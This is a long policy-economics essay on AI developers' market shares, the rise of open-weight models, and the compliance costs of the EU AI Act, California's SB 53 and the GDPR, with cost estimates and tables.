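The best example for the other side is xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which had the fastest recent growth of the three on Ramp. In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid it, up 2.2 points from September. That gain was twice Anthropic's and raised SpaceXAI's share by more than half. xAI had also done well on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast processed 652 billion of the 5.4 trillion tokens that passed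 through OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025, or about 12%, more than any other model.

A developer with the lowest score in the index has twice grown quickly. Kharazian attributes the recent growth to a good coding product, a popular consumer agent and a great deal of computing power, and doesn't mention disclosure. Those factors seem enough to explain the growth without disclosure playing a part. A small share can also rise by half in a month more easily than a large one.

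With 13 firms, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only a handful of these firms have a market share to correlate. The scores are also old. They describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which have had several successors since. Mistral's score fell 37 points in the previous year, so a developer's disclosure can change quickly. Large developers also attract lawsuits and have more secrets to protect, so a big market share may cause low disclosure rather than the reverse.

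### The move to open-weight models

Market share has shifted much more between types of model than between companies. On OpenRouter, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

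The data company Databricks reports a similar move among larger firms. It publishes an index of the AI requests its customers route through its Unity Gateway product. The index covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Databricks révèle l'essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. These figures cover only the models that Databricks hosts, and they count American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS alongside the Chinese ones.

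Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a third gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, while they accounted for under 4% of spending. Their share of tokens had reached 56% by August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

| Source of the data | Earlier open-weight share of tokens or usage | Later share | Open-weight share of spending |
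|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% (December 2025) | 78% (November 2026) | just over a quarter |
| Vercel | 11% (April 2026) | 56% (August 2026) | under 4% (June 2026) |
| Databricks | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) | – |
| Menlo Ventures | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) | 4% |

I would trust the direction of the gateway data more than the levels. Companies use gateways partly to switch between models, and a bank that buys directly from Anthropic never appears in the data. OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks also earn money from customers who mix models. Menlo's 19%, which covers companies' use more broadly, is probably closer to the figure for an ordinary firm. Fortune (2026) reported that the share of AI-buying businesses on Ramp that paid for platforms serving open models rose only from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

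Closed models' weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew roughly 15-fold over the year, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to about 55 trillion. They still lost share because OpenRouter's total weekly traffic grew much faster, from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion.

Some developers with low disclosure scores have done very well. DeepSeek, which scored 32 points, had 22.6% of Vercel's tokens in June. In August it also overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software. IBM's models are also open-weight and have the best disclosure in the industry, but they did not become popular. Meta's open-weight Llama models scored about the same as DeepSeek's, but Databricks now counts Meta under "other". The three open-weight suppliers that Databricks lists by name are DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot,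 all Chinese. Zhipu never answered the index's researchers, and they did not score Moonshot.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into this trend. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

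Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so measures of spending can miss this use almost entirely. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year.

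The chairmen are arguing for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and risky parts of critical infrastructure, and their three companies are examples chosen by investigators who were already worried. Even so, the reasons they give for adoption are cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and none of these is about avoiding audits. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, came closer to saying that companies want to avoid audits. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will, as always, ignore security and safety for a lower upfront cost.

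### Could audit costs explain the price gap?

In the week of 9 November, open-weight models processed 73% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for only a little over a quarter of the spending, so a token from a closed model cost on average nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. The same calculation gives a ratio of about ten for Vercel's June figures and about six for Menlo's.

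A rough calculation converts this into cents. OpenRouter's agents, programs that work through a task by calling a model many times, paid 12 cents per million tokens that week, and its human users paid 41 cents. Agents account for about four-fifths of the tokens, so the average was about 18 cents. On this basis, closed models cost near 50 cents per million tokens and open ones near 6, a gap of roughly 44 cents. The closed figure is plausible because Ramp's customers were paying OpenAI 48 cents in September.

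At ordinary cloud prices, storing logs for a year adds about a tenth of a cent per million tokens. Having a second model read every token to look for misuse would add 6 cents per million at the open-weight price. This estimate is high because a smaller model could do the job, and much of what agents send is earlier text that the monitor has already read. Logging and monitoring together would therefore add about 6 cents. A closed provider that stopped both could cut its price from 50 cents to 44, which is still about seven times the price of the open models.

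Documentation and outside audits are fixed costs, so their cost per token falls as volume rises. A developer that sells a quadrillion tokens a year, about a third of what OpenRouter handled, would have to spend $440 million a year on accountability to explain a price gap of 44 cents per million tokens. One that sells 10 trillion would have to spend only $4.4 million, which a serious compliance programme might cost. These costs could therefore explain the price gap for a small closed developer, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have most of the closed market.

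The averages overstate the gap between comparable products, because customers may send easier work to open models. Mozilla compared models of similar ability in September. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader on an index of general ability, at 60% of the price, and two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5, at 30% of the price. Accountability costs would have to make up 40% of the closed leader's price to explain the smaller discount.

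There are simpler reasons for the low prices. Once a developer releases a model's weights, any cloud company can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A closed developer also has to recover its training costs. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that Chinese developers run heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. It also cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, those developers do gain by breaking rules, but those rules have little to do with logs or audits.

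The overhead also includes features that a careful firm withholds, and the evidence for the original claim is better here. Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. The committees cite an estimate that someone could cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400. A customer who wants that ability can therefore get it free from the less careful developer. But few buyers want it, and Airbnb is very unlikely to have wanted it for its guest assistant.

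### Capability and control over data

Open-weight models also became good enough to work well as agents in 2026, according to OpenRouter. Only a few developers had such models in January and February, and open-weight models joined them as the year went on. Mozilla puts open-weight models about four months behind the leading closed ones. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said in July that a Moonshot model was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026). But most spending still goes to the strongest models. On Ramp, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of AI spending in October, up from 67.7% in September, according to Kharazian.

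Control over data is harder to separate from accountability. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps its prompts in-house, can train the model further on its own records and needn't worry that a supplier will learn from its data. It also avoids the supplier's monitoring. Anthropic's log rule gave some firms a new reason to run their own models in June, a month before Databricks' figures begin, but those firms could have kept using older Claude models instead.

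Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers suggests that compliance is harder with open models, which counts against the idea that customers switch to them to avoid it. In the survey, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, almost as many as named the cost of computing (27%). Closed providers usually supply security certificates, health-privacy terms and zero data retention, while a company that runs its own model has to arrange these itself. Switching to an open model therefore moves this work from the provider to the customer, and may well increase it for a small customer.

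Price and capability seem to me enough to explain most of the shift in market share, though data control seems to matter more for regulated firms. Audit costs may have added a few cents per million tokens.

### Two ways of being hard to audit

Open-weight models are often called less auditable. The claim can be about the developer's conduct, such as what data it trained on and what dangers it tested for, or about a particular use of a model, such as what a company's chatbot told a customer and why.

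The large open-weight developers are opaque, though not uniformly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Chinese labs have mostly published details of their models. Scores in Wan and colleagues' index support this. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed 75% of the information the index covers on a model's basic design, while OpenAI, Google and Amazon disclosed none. On monitoring after release, however, OpenAI disclosed 71% and both Chinese developers disclosed nothing. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

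An open-weight model can be easier to audit than a closed one. Suppose Airbnb's assistant wrongly refuses a guest a refund. Airbnb can keep every prompt and answer because the model runs on servers it controls. The weights don't change unless Airbnb changes them, so its engineers can run the same request through the same model months later and see how altering a detail affects the answer. With a closed model, they would depend on the provider to keep that version available. The firms in Databricks' data send traffic to open and closed models through the same gateway, so they needn't lose their records by moving to an open model.

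Logs only help if the company chooses to keep them, and nobody else will have a copy if it doesn't. A company may also know where a model came from without telling its customers. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. Customers learned this only after an outside developer identified the base model. The committee chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have informed those customers. The list would have cost Anysphere very little to produce, but it might have lost the company some customers. For a company in that position, losing customers would be a larger cost of accountability than the paperwork.

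## The EU AI Act: compliance costs and moving deadlines

Anthropic and IBM acted voluntarily when Anthropic stored its customers' prompts and IBM published the budget of one of its models, but the European Union makes some record-keeping compulsory. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, takes effect in stages and covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. A careless rival can't avoid the Act by moving abroad unless it also gives up its European customers. Such a rival could still gain if compliance is expensive, or if firms that comply early spend money before others have to. Estimates of the compliance cost for a single high-risk system range from about 4% to more than 200% of its development cost, and the EU has already moved the main deadline once.

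### Duties that create records

The longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. These are AI systems with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit or exam marking, and AI safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), a company must do three things before selling one: set up a risk management process, set up a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products), and write technical documentation that lets an authority check its work. It must then put the system through a conformity assessment, which the company carries out itself for most of the listed uses.

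The Act's traceability rules are mainly in Articles 12 and 19. A high-risk system must record events automatically while it runs, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Companies that use the system must do the same with the logs they control. Six months is about six times as long as Anthropic's 30 days, but the Act requires less detail. The logs must record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but they needn't include a copy of every prompt.

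Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have different duties. They must document how they trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and developers of these models must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open-source models below that level can skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary. These rules don't require developers to store customers' prompts, so OpenAI could offer zero data retention in Europe without breaking them.

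### The Commission's estimate and the study behind it

The European Commission published an impact assessment alongside its proposal for the Act in April 2021. The assessment's figures came from a study the Commission had paid for, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), but the Commission left out several of the study's costs. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) warn that the two documents are separate sources. Much of the later argument came from confusing them.

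Renda and colleagues listed the tasks that each requirement creates, used German government tables to estimate how long such tasks take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. For an average system, which they assumed costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated 343 hours of work, or €10,977. Security testing, purchased data and a fifth of a full-time employee brought the total to €29,277, about 17% of the development cost.

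| Requirement | Cost per system (Renda and colleagues) | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the buyer pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because competent firms do this anyway |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

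The Commission then reduced the estimate by about a third, to €6,000 to €7,000 per system, reasoning that firms already do some of the remaining work. It puts this at 4–5% of the development cost, although its figures work out to 3.5–4.1%. If an outside body has to check the system's documents, the Commission adds €3,000 to €7,500.

Estimates of compliance costs normally leave out what good firms already do. This is the right way to measure what a new law costs a careful firm, but it understates how far a careless firm can undercut one. A company that skips accuracy testing saves the €10,733 whether or not the law requires the testing. The cost gap between the two firms is therefore closer to 17% than to 4%, although part of the careful firm's extra spending buys a product that works better.

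Documentation and record-keeping, the part of compliance that makes a system traceable, costs €4,390, or 2.6% of the development cost. That includes only about 37 hours of staff time. If these figures are roughly right, the cost of logs and paperwork alone would rarely determine which product a customer buys.

### The cost of a quality management system

The Commission also left out the quality management system, which in Renda and colleagues' study costs far more than everything in the table. They estimate €193,000 to €330,050 for a company that starts from nothing, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. That range also covers an information security system, outside audits and the paperwork for one product, though people often quote it as the price of the quality system alone. A company that only needs to upgrade an existing quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800.

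The Commission reasoned that companies whose products undergo outside checks already have quality systems. Its staff told ITIF that counting the cost of these systems would be "misleading" (*The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, 2021). The argument is good for a maker of medical devices but poor for a start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants, because no earlier product law required the start-up to build a quality system.

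The study's range doesn't fit the start-up either. The Act doesn't require an outside assessment for hiring software, so the company could drop the audits and the document review. Its costs would then be roughly €125,000 to €225,000 at the start and €62,400 a year after that. The yearly amount covers one full-time employee at €32 an hour, a wage that looks low for someone who can run a quality system for AI.

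### The €31 billion figure

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, published a far higher estimate. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

Renda's team replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study. They thought Mueller had probably multiplied their 17% by all the money that Europe would spend on AI. The arithmetic supports this, since the high forecast for European AI investment from 2021 to 2025 totals about €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. The calculation treats every AI system in Europe as high-risk, but the Commission expected 5–15% of systems to be, and Renda's team assumed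 10%.

Renda and colleagues' own yearly forecasts show how much the answer depends on such choices.

| Assumptions | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems are high-risk, firms do none of the work already, high forecast of spending | €31.3 billion |
| As above, but 35% of systems are high-risk | €11.0 billion |
| As above, but 10% are high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| As above, and firms already do part of the work | €2.4 billion |
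| As above, with the low forecast of spending | €1.0 billion |

None of these totals includes certification, which would roughly double the bill for 2025 in the study's model.

The 35% in the table comes from Mueller, who answered the criticism by telling Tech Monitor that the sectors the Act touches make up as much as 35% of the European economy and that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary. The 10% is indeed a guess, but the Act regulates particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers grading and admissions but not timetable planning. Mueller's investment figures are also hard to reconcile, because the €10.9 billion loss that Tech Monitor reports is 6% of the €182 billion, not 20%.

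Mueller also wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. That is about the top of the study's range (€330,050) plus a year's maintenance (€71,400). A Commission official pointed out that the expert behind those numbers was describing a 100-person company that makes medical devices and has no quality system. The study's first-year estimate for a 50-person company is €216,000 to €319,000, which is lower but still substantial.

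Mueller replied that if most companies already have quality systems, the Act favours them over newcomers, who don't. The Commission never fully answered this. The official pointed to support programmes for small firms, but the Commission concedes in its own assessment that these would not completely offset the cost.

The €31 billion figure is still in use, though the argument about it has ended. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion piece, uses it in the title. Bonefeld-Dahl runs DIGITALEUROPE, the main lobby group for Europe's technology industry.

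Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, tested the 17% method on a modelled software company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. Applying the percentage to revenue gave a cost of about €4 million a year and implied, absurdly, that 71 employees would work on compliance. When they priced the actual tasks and software subscriptions instead, they got €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, and fewer than three employees. Their figure leaves out the risk management process, so the true cost would be somewhat higher.

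### The same bill for three firms

These costs depend little on a company's size, so they are easy to compare across firms. The table shows the low end of Renda and colleagues' estimate for a company without a quality system, and the Commission's highest figure for adding one more AI system, €14,500, which includes an outside check.

| Annual revenue | New quality system and first year's upkeep (€264,400) | Each later year (€71,400) | One more system (€14,500) |
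|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 13.2% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| €50 million | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| €5 billion | 0.005% | 0.001% | 0.0003% |

If the €2 million firm has a 10% profit margin, the first year's bill exceeds its profit. The firm could try to raise its prices by 13%, but its customers would notice. The €5 billion firm could easily pay the bill.

A very small firm would pay a little less than the table suggests. Renda and colleagues treat half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and let the other half grow with the number of employees. At the low end, this gives

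cost = €167,100 + €97,300 × (employees ÷ 100).

A 20-person firm with €2 million in revenue would pay about €187,000 in compliance costs, or 9.3% of its revenue. For a 100-person firm, nearly two-thirds of the cost does not depend on headcount.

Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, warned that the cost would cut the profits of the average small or medium-sized company by 40%. That calculation assumes sales of €10 million, which is the upper limit for a "small" business in EU law and well above the average. The Commission, in turn, understates the burden by comparing a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 with the €174,000 of value that the average small or medium-sized company adds in a typical year. A new quality system would cost more than €174,000.

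Even so, the €2 million firm would mostly lose customers to bigger firms that also comply, or it might leave the business altogether. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated systems. The Commission expected this too, and gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its maker doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. It wrote that the right not to suffer discrimination should then prevail over the lost business. A careless firm would gain only if it kept selling such software in the EU without being caught.

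### General-purpose models

Complying with the AI Act costs little compared with building a general-purpose model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the two costs during the final negotiations over the Act. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, wanted stricter rules for the largest models. Its analysis estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, which was the strictest under negotiation and went further than the final law.

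The memo assumes that a developer needs five extra people for three months to test a model, two of them on salaries of nearly €425,000 a year. With outside evaluators (€101,162) and documentation and quality management (€360,000), the total cost is about €824,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations, or 1.34% of the investment. For a model a hundred times larger, the total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment. For OpenAI's GPT-4, which the memo prices at €457 million, the share is 0.22%.

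The percentages are probably too low, since the memo includes the full price of chips that a developer keeps using for later models. But even if staff and electricity were GPT-4's only costs, compliance would be only about 2.4% of the total.

A larger problem is that the memo leaves out the cost of lawsuits that can follow disclosures about training data, and the cost of a delayed launch. Renda and colleagues admit the same gap for high-risk systems, where a company may have to wait for a certificate before it can sell.

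### What firms have actually spent

All of these estimates predate the rules they describe, and very few costs have been measured. Companies don't yet have to meet the high-risk duties, so researchers can only measure the cost of preparing for them. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but no large developer appears to have published what it spends on them.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey of 15 people about how their organisations handle the Act. Seven of them (about 47%) said their organisation spent less than ten hours a month complying with laws such as the AI Act and the EU's privacy law. At the €32 rate, that is less than €3,840 a year, compared with the €62,400 that Renda and colleagues allowed for upkeep alone. Most of the work was manual, and nobody was yet collecting evidence of compliance automatically. The respondents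 expected the effort to rise substantially once the Act applied in full. The sample is too small to represent European industry, and because the survey came before the deadline, the low figure may only mean that firms had put the work off.

In a newer forecast, the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that changes to EU rules on AI, data and cybersecurity could together save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

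### Why the EU moved the deadline

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

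The official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets broad aims, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to work out what those aims mean in practice. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the law requires and then persuade an authority that it is right. Missing standards can also raise compliance costs directly. Under the Commission's proposal, makers of systems that identify people by their faces in public places could check their own products if they followed a standard, but otherwise had to pay an outside body to do it.

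DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued that missing standards and guidance made a pause necessary. The Commission first suggested that the duties begin only when the standards and support tools were in place. The final law sets fixed dates, so if the standards are late again, the duties could take effect in 2027 without them.

### What the delay did to firms that were ready

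A company that had its quality system running by August 2026 was sixteen months early, because the deadline had moved. The cost of being early can be estimated from Renda and colleagues' figures. Upkeep over those sixteen months comes to €95,200. Spending the €193,000 to €330,000 for setup that much sooner costs €26,000 to €44,000 at an interest rate of 10% a year. The total is €121,000 to €139,000, or about 0.3% of a year's revenue for a €50 million firm and 6–7% for a €2 million one.

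Some of that money is still well spent. A bank may want its software suppliers to have a quality system even if the law doesn't require one, and a firm that has one will be ready in 2027. But if the final standards differ from what the firm guessed, it may have to redo some of the work.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the requirements, because the Act doesn't apply in full to systems already on the market when the duties begin. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system in a listed use that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date. So a company can launch unchecked hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it for years. Before the postponement, the cutoff was August 2026.

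The exemption has limits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change. AI products also need frequent updates, and a large enough update makes a system subject to all the duties. The exemption will most benefit firms that sell a stable product and have good lawyers who can argue that each update is minor.

There is little evidence of what the early firms did after the postponement, or whether they lost customers to rivals that had waited. The survey of 15 people suggests that many organisations had not spent much by the summer of 2026. If that is typical, the objection that the delay punished firms that paid early is right in principle but applies to few of them.

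The effect on the next deadline may be more serious. Suppose that a company which waits and then has to rush pays 30% more for a €193,000 set-up, an extra €58,000. Another postponement of the same length would save it about €121,000. Waiting is then the better choice if the company thinks there is more than roughly a one-in-three chance of a second delay. After the events of July 2026, many managers might think so. Cooley advises its clients to keep preparing, which is sensible, though a law firm has an interest in giving that advice.

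The new regulation also extended some relief to medium-sized firms. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can now use simpler documentation and, like small firms, get lower caps on fines and more proportionate requirements for their quality systems. This helps the €2 million and €50 million firms in the table above without rewarding late compliance, because eligibility depends on size.

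### Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models

The postponement did not change the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow them since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

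The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. These requests are only an early step, and no developer appears to have paid a fine under the Act so far. By early December 2026, a developer that had ignored its duties since August 2025 could therefore have gone 16 months without a sanction, which is longer than leading models now take to go out of date. For the first 12 of those months, the law ruled out fines.

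The Commission has also drafted rules on limitation periods, which set how long after a breach it can impose a fine. A long period would help careful firms, because evidence about how a company trained a model often comes out years later, in a lawsuit or a leak. If the period is short, a company that broke the rules would keep what it gained.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff. In 2021, the Commission estimated that the scheme would need ten full-time staff at EU level and between one and 25 in each member state, but its proposal did not yet have rules for general-purpose models. The work has since grown considerably. According to Orrick, the new regulation makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on their maker's own model, which would include ChatGPT, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. It also clarifies the office's powers to inspect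 companies on site and lets it recover its costs from those that broke the rules.

### Signing the code of practice, or not

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice detailing how developers can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

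A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it has to show by some other route that it meets them. The Commission has said that such a company may receive more requests for information. When setting a fine, the Commission must take account of commitments a developer made under the code. So refusing should make dealings with the regulator more burdensome, while signing adds day-to-day work, such as writing safety reports on each new model.

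Neither group has visibly lost customers because of its choice. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code and gained share of companies' API spending over the following year, while Google signed and lost share. Among those that held back, xAI grew quickly from a small base and Meta's share stayed small. Price and quality explain these changes better than signing does. European customers, who are the most likely to care about the code, are a small part of the data.

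Companies that sign the code can also differ widely in how open they are with the public. IBM and Mistral both signed all of it, but they scored near opposite ends of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Under the code, developers prepare documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models but need not publish most of it, so a developer can be fairly auditable and still look opaque to the public.

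### California's threshold

California deals with fixed costs by exempting smaller firms from the heaviest duties. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. All must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and give the state summaries of the risks they find when they use their models internally. A €2 million firm pays nothing, and for a large developer the cost is trivial. A weakness of the revenue test is that a start-up that gives away its weights, and so earns little, could stay below the line however many companies use its model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2%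 of revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

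## The GDPR: what a privacy law did to market shares

Companies have barely begun to comply with the AI Act, so nobody can yet measure its effect on market shares. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that also requires records and threatens large fines, has applied since 25 May 2018, long enough for economists to measure its effect. They found that large firms, Google above all, lost less business than small ones. Nobody ranked the firms by how well they complied, so this is better evidence about firm size than about poor compliance.

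The GDPR covers personal data about people in the EU, including the identifiers in cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. A company needs a legal ground for using such data, and European regulators expect websites to get visitors' active consent for tracking. A company must also keep a record of how it processes personal data, assess risky uses, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's data on request (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*). It must collect no more data than it needs, so a careful firm keeps good records but holds less data. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Under the older national laws, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*).

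### Websites cut their vendors

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell their advertising, count their visitors or host their videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors as the page loads, so a researcher can list them by opening the page. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, did this 14 times between May and December 2018 for 27,303 popular websites, using a connection that appeared to come from France. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4. About three-quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline.

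The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000. Here, a vendor's share is its percentage of all links between websites and vendors. The index rose from 146 to 171. The combined share of Google's services rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Concentration fell among the remaining vendors.

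| Change since just before the GDPR | After 1 week | After 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all kinds | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Vendors per site, advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration index, all vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Concentration index, advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Google and Facebook lost customers but gained market share because smaller vendors lost more. Facebook's tools were on 49.8% of the sites before the GDPR deadline and 45.0% a week later.

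Johnson and colleagues had no proper control group, since even American sites had to follow the law if they targeted European visitors. They compared vendor use before and after the law, which is fairly reliable over one week but much less so over six months, because vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites the 17% figure as a sign that small firms are increasingly at a disadvantage, but that figure describes the first week.

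Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after, and found a much smaller shift. Google's share rose by 0.3 points from 29.7%, and the index rose by 1.7%. Johnson and colleagues counted each Google service as a separate vendor, while Peukert and colleagues counted the whole company, but grouping Johnson and colleagues' figures by company would still give a rise of about a fifth. The more likely reason for the gap is that Peukert and colleagues used records from servers in California, and websites showed European visitors fewer vendors than they showed others. For European visitors, the larger estimate is probably more accurate in the first week, but Google's gain was at most about three points.

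Google's gains were in analytics (up 1.4 points) and advertising (up 0.4), which depend on personal data. It lost 1.1 points in video players.

The law also changed sites that it did not cover. Websites outside the EU with no European audience cut their third-party connections by about 2% on average, even though they could have kept every tracker and taken business from sites that didn't. European sites with European visitors cut theirs by about 8%. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, adds that multinational companies often apply European protections worldwide because one set of rules is simpler to run.

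### Why websites kept Google

Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and dropped only one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that compliance costs grow more slowly than firm size, as with the AI Act's quality systems. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If the smaller business sells $50 million a year and the larger one $5 billion, compliance would cost them 3.4% and 1.4% of sales. A large vendor can also spread the cost of lawyers and standard contracts over millions of websites.

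The customer's own liability probably mattered more. Under the GDPR, a website still bears legal risk after it gives data to a vendor. It must tell visitors who receives their data and make sure that the vendor follows the law. Visitors can sue the site over a vendor's violation when the two are jointly responsible. A small publisher can't inspect an advertising firm's servers, so it chooses a firm it has heard of. Like the buyer in Akerlof's used-car market, it can't tell good sellers from bad, but it can also be liable for a bad seller's violations.

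In *Google consolidated market share after European privacy law*, Fox Business reported a similar explanation from Cliqz, which made a privacy-focused browser and studied tracking four months after the law began to apply. Cliqz's reasons for Google's gain included Google's greater compliance resources and website owners choosing "safer" vendors. Cliqz also thought that Google had used its power over publishers to get them to work with fewer advertising firms. If so, some of the gain came from market power and would not appear in a market without a dominant supplier.

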